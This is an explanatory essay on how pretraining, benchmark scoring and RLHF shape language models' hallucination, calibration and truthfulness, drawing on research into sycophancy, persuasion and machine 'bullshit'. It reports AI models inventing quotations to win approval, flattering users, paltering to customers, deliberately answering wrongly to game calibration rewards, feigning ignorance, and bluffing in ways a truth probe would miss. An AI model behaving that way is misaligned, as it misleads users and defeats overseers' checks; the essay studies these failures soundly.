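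The result assumes that the training text has no errors, that no pattern helps to predict the facts, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask about facts in the same proportions as the text covers them. Real text meets none of these conditions exactly, though Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where it departs from them. The bound also doesn't explain some hallucinations. Models have often invented references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles.

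The remaining assumption is that δ is small. If a model gave too much probability to all the responses above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities down would reduce its loss, so pretraining should correct the mismatch. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested a related kind of calibration. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in this sense, but post-trained models and models that reasoned step by step before answering often weren't.

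Simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) support the predicted trade-off. Hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and, in some cases, halved its hallucinations.

### Why guessing scores well

Post-training could teach a model to write "I don't know", but developers judge the result largely by test scores. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly, guessing earns p points on average, so it raises the expected score whenever p is above zero.

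Kalai and colleagues found that only one of ten influential benchmarks gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave only a little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right 20.6% of the time and wrong 76.8% of the time. The later GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors but had lower accuracy. It answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and gave no answer to the rest.

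An old remedy is to subtract points for errors. If an error costs t/(1 − t) points, an answer is worth

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

on average. This is positive only when p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. For t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Average score with no penalty | Average score when an error costs 3 |
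|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −2.99 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess when errors are harmless and abstain when they are harmful. They tried this with four leading models from 2025, along with a precaution in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the precaution lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer comparing accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. The experiment shows which method each scoring rule favours, but not how much of the hallucination in released models is due to benchmarks.

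Telling a model the penalty for errors doesn't ensure that it will respond sensibly. When the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, so they would have done better by never answering.

In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow a confidence threshold given in the prompt. They argue that an earlier attempt failed because of how a common training algorithm handles rewards. The algorithm compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. If the answers earned only two different rewards, a 9-point penalty for an error then has the same effect on training as a 1-point penalty. Without the division, a four-billion-parameter model learned to adjust to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 10%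 to 90%, the share of questions it declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. On obscure facts, where the model could answer only about 5% of questions correctly, its accuracy was on average 38 percentage points below the threshold.

### Paying for honest confidence

Developers can also ask a model to state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this with the Brier score, a measure that weather forecasters have long used. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

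R = c − (q − c)².

For an answer with a chance p of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so a model scores best by stating its actual chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model should still give the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.25 on average if it states 50% confidence and 0 if it states 100%.

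This reward is closely related to the threshold penalties. Suppose a model answers whenever its stated confidence exceeds t, earning 1 − t if it is right and losing t if it is wrong. R is twice the model's average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on questions about supplied passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. They grouped its answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The gap was 0.37 after training on correctness alone and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the gap with the new reward was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the base model, so confidence on unfamiliar kinds of questions was better but still unreliable.

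Doubling the weight on the Brier score can make a deliberately wrong answer more rewarding than an honest one. If the reward subtracts twice the squared error, an honest answer earns p(2p − 1) on average, which is negative when p is below one half, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found that models learn to give such wrong answers. With the doubled weight, a small model's accuracy fell from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions in one set and from 63% to 53% on the easiest. On one set of maths problems, it fell almost to zero. With the original weight, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of its level under ordinary training.

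Other researchers have extended the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that a model states about its reasoning. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) had a model give several answers with a confidence for each, and rewarded the number of right answers minus the average squared error of the confidences. On medical cases with more than one acceptable diagnosis, its three answers included 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 for three attempts by a model trained to give one answer. But its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

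### Search tools and calibrated guessers

Many current systems can search the web, which weakens the argument about pretraining. A birthday missing from the training text may be on a web page, and the bound on errors doesn't account for search. The argument about test scores still applies, because some birthdays are not public and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing when a search fails.

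A more philosophical objection is that a model can be perfectly calibrated without any information about the right answer, like the one that gives every date a probability of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues add that a model could be wrong every time and still have no calibration error if it stated 0% confidence in each answer. In Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of why base models are calibrated, a model likewise has to predict which answers it is likely to give, but not which one is right.

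The reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* depends on more than accuracy and calibration. It is also higher when a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer half of their questions correctly. One always states 50% confidence and earns an average reward of 0.25. The other states 100% when it is right and 0% when it is wrong, and earns 0.5, although both are perfectly calibrated. The trained model made this distinction only moderately well. On the questions about passages, where its calibration was nearly perfect, its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.69.

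An answer counts as right here if it matches the answer key. If the key contains a common mistake, a model scores highest by giving that mistake with full confidence. Many requests have no answer key, so developers often rely on people's ratings instead.

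## What does a reward for approval do to truthfulness?

A reward for approval favours truth only as far as raters notice errors, because they can't mark an answer down for an error they miss.

Suppose a model's confident answers are right with probability q, and a rater catches a false one with probability d. Assume for now that raters approve every confident answer unless they catch an error in it. A confident answer then fails only if it is false and the rater notices, so its chance of approval is

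1 − (1 − q)d.

The model could instead hedge, for example by writing that it isn't sure. Let h be the chance that raters approve a hedged answer.

Suppose a model has a probability q = 0.3 of answering a hard question correctly, and raters approve a hedged answer with probability h = 0.6. If raters catch 40% of errors, a confident answer has a 1 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 72% chance of approval, which is higher than the hedged answer's even though the confident answer is probably wrong. If raters catch 90% of errors, that chance falls to 37%, and the hedged answer is more likely to be approved. The two chances are equal when the share of errors caught is d = (1 − h)/(1 − q), which is about 0.57 here. If raters dislike hedging so much that h is below q, the confident answer is more likely to be approved even when they catch every error.

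A model that answers confidently can raise its approval by being right more often or by being more persuasive, which makes its errors harder to catch. If q is the chance that an answer is right and d is the chance that an error is caught, each percentage point added to q raises approval by d points, and each point cut from d raises it by 1 − q points. With q = 0.3 and d = 0.4, ten points of accuracy add four points of approval, while ten points of persuasiveness add seven. For a model that is right 90% of the time, with d unchanged, the same changes add four points and one point. Persuasion therefore raises approval most on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

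Real RLHF is less direct, because the reward comes from a second network, the reward model. That network adds errors of its own, but it learns from the same raters.

### Does truth earn nothing?

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth. According to the paper, raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, none of which encodes truth. This leaves "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient", meaning that making an answer more truthful would not change its reward.

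In the approval model, replacing a false confident answer with a true one raises the chance of approval by d, from 1 − d to 1, so DeVilling's claim is exactly right only when d is zero. In one of the paper's examples, d is close to zero. A model with no access to shipping records predicts that a package will arrive in three to five business days, and a rater who judges the answer immediately can't tell whether it is correct. The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a higher d, because a rater can look it up in seconds.

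DeVilling presents the paper as conceptual and reports no new measurements of how often raters catch errors. The paper claims that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty, which concerns h rather than d. When h is low, bluffing can earn more reward than admitting uncertainty, even with careful raters.

A reward for approval can also favor false answers over true ones. Suppose raters reject a true answer with probability e. The average extra reward for a true answer is then d − e, which is negative if raters reject true answers more often than they catch false ones. This could easily happen with a rater who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

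### Agreeing with the user

A user's opinion can also make an assistant's answers less truthful. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, across four kinds of task. They also found that answers matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in the human preference data used to train such assistants, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

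A preference of this kind doesn't make a model more sycophantic on every question. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does, using a standard idealization in which training multiplies the probability of each answer y by a factor that depends on its reward r(y):

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) · exp(β · r(y)).

Here β is the strength of the training. Suppose a user wrongly suggests an answer, and the model initially agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80%. If agreeing earns one unit more reward than correcting and β is 1, the odds of agreeing rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2.72 = 0.68, a probability of 40%. If agreeing earns one unit less, the probability falls to 8%. If the model initially never agrees with the falsehood, training leaves the probability at zero.

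Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor agreeing with a user's mistake over correcting it. They took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of answers to pick from. On the other prompts, picking answers this way made agreement less common.

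A reward learned from people's preferences therefore favoured correcting the user on most of these prompts. Telling the model to agree or correct may have produced answers unlike those it would write unprompted, but the selection test used ordinary answers and its result was in the predicted direction. Training can still have a bad net effect, since a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the version before it.

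Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes explain much of this preference, Shapira and colleagues expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers. They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a false belief. The correction requires detecting such answers reliably during training, and they did not test it by training a model.

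Besides rewards for approval, imitation of example conversations may teach a model to give way when a user objects. Training on these examples comes before any training on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 versions of open models from five families, taken at successive stages of training, including this one. Base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, while every post-trained version did so. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models abandoned firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Ying and colleagues found that post-training also weakens the resemblance between sycophantic answers and other falsehoods in a model's activations.

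Released products have had this problem too. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI report attributing a decline in model behaviour to too much weight on short-term preference signals.

### Wrong answers that pass inspection

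Besides agreeing with people, a model could win approval without being right by making its errors harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether approval training has this effect. It used models with about seven billion parameters. One answered questions about long stories, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

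For the stories, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to this kind of question and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they imitated a hurried evaluator by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests.

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points in the three experiments, but correctness hardly improved. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted is a direct measure of 1 − d:

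| Experiment | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training | Implied change in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 0.59 to 0.35 |
| Stories, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 0.53 to 0.30 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 0.70 to 0.52 |

The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. In one case, a model made up quotations full of statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator accepted the answer because of them. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which the programs often passed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they had not become lazier.

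Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later checked the code for the story experiments and report, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the reward models never saw the stories. The reward models could score how an argument sounded but couldn't check it, so during training d was close to zero for anything that depended on the story. The model being trained saw only the beginning of each story, which in about 86–88% of examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could earn more reward only by becoming more persuasive.

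Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward, giving both models the full story. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and prompted it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49%, about the level of guessing, to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the gain came from the full text.

This is good evidence that a reward learned from human preferences can improve accuracy, even when the preferences are about chatbots in general. It doesn't show that the trained model's remaining errors were easy to catch, because the researchers didn't repeat the study with human judges. They also retested only one of the three experiments. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

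In the LessWrong version of the re-examination, Wen and colleagues reply that reward models without the stories are realistic, because people short of time can't check a long article either. That is true of some raters, but the original paper did not mention that its reward models lacked the stories, and it presented its training as standard practice. The two results are compatible, because the original reward models had almost no way to catch an error, while the re-examination's could compare the answer with the story.

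### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. Liars have to keep track of the truth because they want to hide it, whereas bullshitters want to make an impression and don't care whether what they say is true. Some of what bullshitters say may therefore be true by accident. As DeVilling recounts, Frankfurt thought this indifference made bullshit "a greater enemy of the truth than lies are".

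In 2024, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea of bullshit to ChatGPT and distinguished two kinds. Soft bullshit is speech produced without concern for truth. Hard bullshit also involves an attempt to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. A model doesn't need beliefs to produce soft bullshit, because it can generate text without concern for truth even if it has none. Frankfurt's full notion seems to require beliefs, since a speaker can only disregard beliefs that it has.

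Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, argue that models can meet the fuller definition. They treat the outcomes a model favours as its effective intent, and its internal picture of reality as its effective belief. They reject Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu's view that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and that any bullshit comes from its designers' intentions. To measure belief, they ask the model a multiple-choice question about a fact and record the probability it gives to the answer "true".

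They then compare these beliefs with what the model claims to a user. If p is the measured belief in a statement and y is 1 when the model claims it is true and 0 when it claims it is false, the Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|,

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose an assistant describes four products and gives a 90% probability that A and B have some feature and a 10% probability that C and D do:

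| Products the assistant claims have the feature | Correlation | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0 |
| C and D | −1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The second row is systematic lying, which also scores 0 because the claims depend entirely on the beliefs. In the last row, the assistant is biased towards "yes" but still denies the feature only when it believes the product lacks it. An increase in the index can therefore reflect a growing bias towards good news or complete indifference.

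Someone who denies that models have beliefs can still accept the index as a comparison between two kinds of output, a quiz answer and a sales pitch. The index doesn't measure activations, so by itself it can't settle whether anything inside the model counts as a belief.

### The shopping assistant

Liang and colleagues applied the index to two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, acting as shopping assistants. A customer wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has a private list of features. In some scenarios the list shows that the cheapest product has the feature, in others it shows that the product lacks it, and in the rest it has no information either way. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction, using 1,200 scenarios of each kind.

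For Llama-3-8B, this is how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature:

| What the assistant's list showed | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

On average across the three kinds of scenario, the assistant's claims matched its list in 71% of cases before training and 44% afterwards. Results for Llama-2-7B were similar.

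In one example, a customer asked which of three televisions had an OLED screen. The original assistant said that the list didn't specify the screen type for two of them and that the third wasn't OLED. After training, it replied that those two "could potentially deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks", which suggests an OLED screen without quite claiming one.

The models' measured beliefs changed much less than their claims did. According to Liang and colleagues, the models stopped reporting the facts more than they became confused about them. Positive claims increased most where the model's belief in the feature was low, and the Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The claims still depended partly on the facts, since even the trained assistant claimed a missing feature less often than a real one.

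Customers gave the top rating to more than 80% of the trained assistant's answers, a much larger share than before training. But paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, became far more common and nearly twice as harmful to the customer's choice.

The experiment is close to the worst case for truthfulness in the approval model. Customers rated the assistant before they could find out whether the product had the feature, so d was close to zero. A customer who rated the assistant after the television arrived would catch many more false assurances. The effects were much smaller in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, where each form of bullshit rose by about 8–10%. Those figures depend on how another model classified paltering and empty rhetoric, and people hardly agreed with one another when they did the same task.

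Newer models don't all behave like the small shopping assistants. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as customer-service agents. It first checked that the agent could work out what the company owed a customer, such as a refund to the original card. It then gave the agent a business reason to refuse, without telling it to lie. Some models rarely made false claims, while others did so in several of the eight areas tested. Further training aimed at honesty reduced false claims, and no reward for serving the company's interests increased them by more than chance would explain. These rewards were for business goals, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about customer satisfaction, but it shows that a reward that creates a bad incentive doesn't always increase false claims.

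### When a program can check only some answers

Replacing people with an automated checker doesn't always remove the problem, because some claims are easier to check than others. Suppose a model has to judge whether a program contains a bug. It can support the verdict "buggy" with an input that makes the program fail, and a test can confirm the failure. But no number of passed tests proves that a program is correct, so a checker that relies on tests will sometimes reward the verdict "correct" when the program has a bug that the tests miss.

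Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. Let b be the reward for the unchecked verdict and r the reward for a "buggy" verdict with an input that works. If the model finds such an input with probability p, then on a buggy program the honest attempt earns pr on average, while the bluff always earns b. Honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1.

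With p = 0.7 and b = 1, a reward of 1.2 for a confirmed bug is too low, because the attempt earns 0.84 on average, which is less than b. A reward of 1.6 raises the average to 1.12.

They tested the rule in seven conditions, using two code models, a logic task and school mathematics. In the logic task, the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. It earned the unchecked reward for answering "it follows" even without a valid proof, but earned the reward for "it doesn't follow" only if it listed everything that does follow. No run that started above the threshold ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where bluffing was possible.

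Some runs just below the threshold recovered because training also improved the model's success rate. Each attempt that passes the check makes later attempts more likely to succeed. The race in the paper's title is over whether the success rate rises enough to make honesty the better-rewarded choice before the model stops attempting. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, with a probability equal to the model's initial success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the checked runs survived, two collapsed and two ended in between.

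The reward for the honest verdict can be too high. When pr/b was 3, both code models found most bugs but also called about half of the correct programs buggy. The researchers therefore recommend keeping the ratio only moderately above 1. They also found that a model trained with a generous reward at first could stay honest after they lowered the reward. A model trained at the lower level from the start fell back to 20–47% honest verdicts.

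In school mathematics, the model got the guaranteed reward for answering "I don't know", so the rule gives the same confidence threshold as the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. After collapse, the model claimed ignorance about problems it could often solve. Too large a reward for caution can therefore make a model misreport what it can do, just as approval of confident errors can.

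### What a probe finds after the answers collapse

Bottman and Oblomkov also examined whether the bluffing models still distinguished true from false. They fitted a probe to a model's activations on the logic task before reinforcement learning, then kept it unchanged. In ten models that later collapsed, the probe still separated statements that follow from those that don't, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99.

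However, the activations had shifted. Statements that follow and statements that don't remained separate, but most of both now lay on the same side of the probe's original cutoff. With that cutoff, the probe labelled 55–98% of the statements that don't follow as ones that do, in line with the models' false verdicts, so a monitor using it would have missed most of the bluffs.

The probe result comes from activations at a single token, in one model with three billion parameters, on one synthetic task. The study's models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps. Near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random seed could end very differently, and many of the experimental conditions had just one run.

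Other probes have failed on models trained with rewards, but a failed probe doesn't show that the information is gone. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, rewarded a model for reporting a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe fitted only on conversations with the ally had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with the rival, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. With an ally, the true number and the number the model should report are always the same, so the probe could have learned either. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

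The prompt stated the secret number, so Jayabahu's second probe may have read a copy of the input. This is less likely in the logic task, because the model has to work out the answer and the researchers matched true and false cases on facts, number of rules and length. Neither study changed the activations to test whether the surviving signal still affects what the model writes.

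## What would a model need in order to be guided by the truth?

A model trained for approval can be right by luck, when users happen to expect the true answer. Similarly, someone who checks a clock that stopped at three will read the correct time if it is three o'clock, but the clock would have shown three at any other hour too.

The simplest of the five definitions of knowledge in *Defining Knowledge* (2024) is true belief, and by that definition the person looking at the clock knows the time. Robert Nozick argued in 1981 that knowledge also requires a belief to track the fact it is about. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) applies this idea to a soldier in a tank who correctly takes someone outside for a civilian. The soldier knows this only if two conditionals hold:

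- If the person were not a civilian, the soldier would not believe that they were.
- If the person were a civilian, the soldier would believe it.

A soldier who takes everyone for a civilian will recognize every real civilian, but will also mistake enemy fighters for civilians. The stopped clock has the same fault, since it shows three at noon as well as at three o'clock.

Experiments can approximate the two conditionals by measuring how often a model makes a claim when the claim is false and when it is true. By this measure, training for customer satisfaction made the small shopping assistant more like the stopped clock, because the assistant became far more likely to say that a product had a feature it lacked.

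### If the facts had been different

It's obvious what would be different about the world if it weren't three o'clock. It is less obvious how to apply Nozick's test to a model whose weights stay fixed after training. *Truth and Subjunctive Theories of Knowledge* (2021) states the test in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have been: in the worlds most like ours where the claim is false, the person doesn't believe it. Suppose a model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. There are several ways this could have been false:

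| How the facts differ | Likely answer | Does the answer track the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| In 1908 parliament chose Dalgety, another candidate, and all later writing reflects this | Dalgety | Yes |
| The capital moves to Sydney a week after training ends | Canberra | No |
| The capital moves, and the user pastes in a news report about it | Sydney | Yes, if the model gives the report enough weight |
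| The capital moves, and the model searches the web | Sydney | Yes, if the search finds a current page and the model uses it |

Similarity to the actual world doesn't clearly determine which row matters. A few different votes in 1908 would have been a small change, but one with more than a century of consequences. A move last week would leave earlier history unchanged but would require a very surprising decision. For facts that change often, such as who holds a sporting title, the most likely reason for an old answer to be false is a change after training. The same weights may therefore track a settled historical fact but not a changeable one.

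Nozick also required that the belief be formed by the same method in the situations being compared. A model can recall an answer, read it in a document or search for it, and each method has to be judged separately. There may be no single answer to whether the model as a whole tracks the truth.

An answer taken from the prompt tracks the facts only as well as the prompt does. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), evidence E confirms a claim H for a model if

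P(H | E) > P(H),

so that the model gives the claim a higher probability after reading the evidence. Models in the study were confident and accurate when they received evidence that fitted the question, and less confident when the evidence was irrelevant. A model needs this kind of sensitivity to learn from a news report. But a forged report could persuade it just as well, and it would then say "Sydney" while Canberra was still the capital.

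Mathematics needs separate treatment because 7 + 5 equals 12 in every possible world. We cannot usefully ask what a model would say if this were false, so the only test is whether it reliably gives the right answer. A model that solves a problem in one wording but fails in another is not reliable enough, and neither is one that recalls a fact only when the question follows the order of an encyclopedia article.

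### What makes a state a belief

Nozick's conditionals are about beliefs, but things without beliefs can also carry accurate information. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of tracks in the snow, from which a walker can learn about the local wildlife even though the snow has no beliefs. For a model itself to be guided by the truth, and not just be useful to people who are, one of its inner states has to function as a belief.

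Frank Ramsey described a belief as a map by which we steer. For a model, steering means choosing words and, if it has tools, actions such as editing a file or running a search. Information that a probe can read but the model never uses in making these choices would therefore not count as a belief.

Bernard Williams and David Velleman held that belief aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues explain this by comparing belief with imagination. You can imagine that you are the head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if you believe it when you aren't, your belief is defective simply because it is false. They argue that a base model's states don't have this standard of correctness. Pretraining adjusts them to fit text, so an inaccurate inner model of the world that predicted the text better than an accurate one would be working as it should.

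According to Hofweber and colleagues, a model could come to aim at truth if raters reward truthfulness, if a camera connects it to its surroundings, or if developers choose its training text for being true. Text that happens to be mostly true wouldn't be enough, because the standard for judging a model's internal states depends on what those states are supposed to do.

This argument may rule out too much. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that evolution favoured reproduction, and yet people track the truth in at least some areas. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* adds the example of an investor who cares only about returns but needs accurate beliefs about companies to earn them. A base model could likewise come to track the truth because doing so helps it predict text.

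Hofweber and colleagues could accept all this, since their claim is about whether falsehood alone makes a state defective. But if evolution could give human beliefs that standard by rewarding only reproduction, it isn't clear why training couldn't give it to a model's states by rewarding only prediction. Selection doesn't always favour accuracy, though. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* cites evolutionary models in which organisms do better by misjudging what is at stake, or by not forming beliefs at all. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether learning to predict gave a particular model states that track the truth.

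Donald Davidson's standard was much stricter. He argued that having beliefs requires some grasp of the difference between a true belief and a false one. Someone who expects a coin in their pocket and finds none is surprised, and for Davidson this surprise involves realizing that the earlier belief was false. On his view, animals without language have no beliefs.

Language models write fluently about error, but an apology such as "You're right, I was mistaken" is poor evidence that a model meets Davidson's requirement, because post-trained models often back down when a user objects, even if their first answer was correct. It would be better evidence if a model dropped an answer when a calculation contradicted it and kept the answer when a user was merely displeased.

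### What preference training selects for

The idea that post-training can make a model's states aim at truth assumes that raters reward truth. If raters approve whatever they believe, a state that tracks their opinions is rewarded at least as much as one that tracks the facts. Hofweber and colleagues concede that the model's states may really be connected to what the raters believe rather than to the truth.

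The states' function could still be to track the truth. As with the frog's fly detector, their function depends on what explains their past success, and success here is the raters' approval. If raters look up Australia's capital before they rate the answer, they approve "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, and training selects for tracking that fact. If they go by their impression, as with a predicted delivery date, they approve the answer because it sounds plausible, whether or not it is true. One training run could therefore give some states the function of tracking the truth and others the function of pleasing raters, depending on the subject.

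An automated check selects for whatever it detects. A proof checker detects valid proofs, which is very close to detecting truth, while two simple unit tests detect only whether a program passes those two tests.

Training can also change how a model uses a truth-tracking state without changing the state itself. The shopping assistants' measured beliefs about products changed much less than their claims did. So even if preference training selects some states for accuracy, the model may still say whatever earns approval.

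### Four tests for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four tests for whether an inner state is enough like a belief to be worth calling one. A state can meet each test to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to be right about most things the model should have been able to learn. We interpret a speaker of an unknown language in a similar way, starting with whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room before moving to topics like monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy to a weaker requirement that beliefs be reasonable, because accuracy is easier to test and true beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. The weaker requirement would allow for a model whose beliefs are reasonable but false because its developer fed it only falsehoods. Probes have met the accuracy requirement on simple facts.

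Coherence requires the state to be consistent with the model's other belief-like states and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. If the model represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". The state should also cover combined sentences, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was French" should work for the two joined by "and". Early probes failed on negations. Later ones handled negation well but were less accurate on sentences with "and" or "or".

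Uniformity requires one method of reading the state to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it because people want to read a model's beliefs about questions they can't answer themselves. In 2024 they saw weak evidence against uniformity. Since then, researchers have found a general truth direction alongside narrower ones, but it is unclear how well the general one works on kinds of lie that weren't in the probe's training data.

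To be guided by the truth, a model must use its internal representation of what is true when it produces an answer. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain, and researchers then shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends holding a newspaper overhead instead, it was probably using that representation. In experiments, shifting a model's activations along a "truth direction", which separates true statements from false ones, has strongly influenced whether the model labels a statement true but has hardly helped it supply the right fact.

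A state could pass all four tests and still not track the truth on unsettled questions. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that on any usable test set, truth coincides with other properties, such as being accepted by scientists. Passing the test of use doesn't guarantee honesty, since a deceiver also benefits from true beliefs.

### Requirements for an inner compass

Being guided by the truth therefore takes more than having belief-like states. A traveller's compass has to respond to north, and a magnet in the traveller's pocket must not pull the needle aside. The traveller has to follow it, and has to be able to correct it against a landmark. A model would need something similar:

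1. An inner state varies with the facts. Models clearly have such states for game boards and simple factual statements, though experiments haven't separated truth from what informed people would say.
2. The state stays put when only approval varies. The evidence here is discouraging, because post-training seems to make sycophantic answers look less like other falsehoods in the activations.
3. The state governs what the model asserts. It sometimes does, as when replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer, but models also claim product features that their own measured beliefs rule out.
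4. The world can correct the state. Search results and failed tests can correct an answer, but they leave the weights as they were, and training on false documents can shift a truth probe's readings along with the answers.

The requirement about approval is hard to test because a knowledgeable user's opinion can be evidence. A fair test would change only what the user hopes to hear. For example, two customers could ask about the same television, one who wants an OLED screen and one who wants to avoid one.

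*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton that relates to the requirement about correction. Helton argues that we ought to change our beliefs when we encounter strong counterevidence, and that we can be obliged to do only what we are able to do. On this view, a state that can't change in response to evidence is not a belief, which seems to rule out anything stored in fixed weights.

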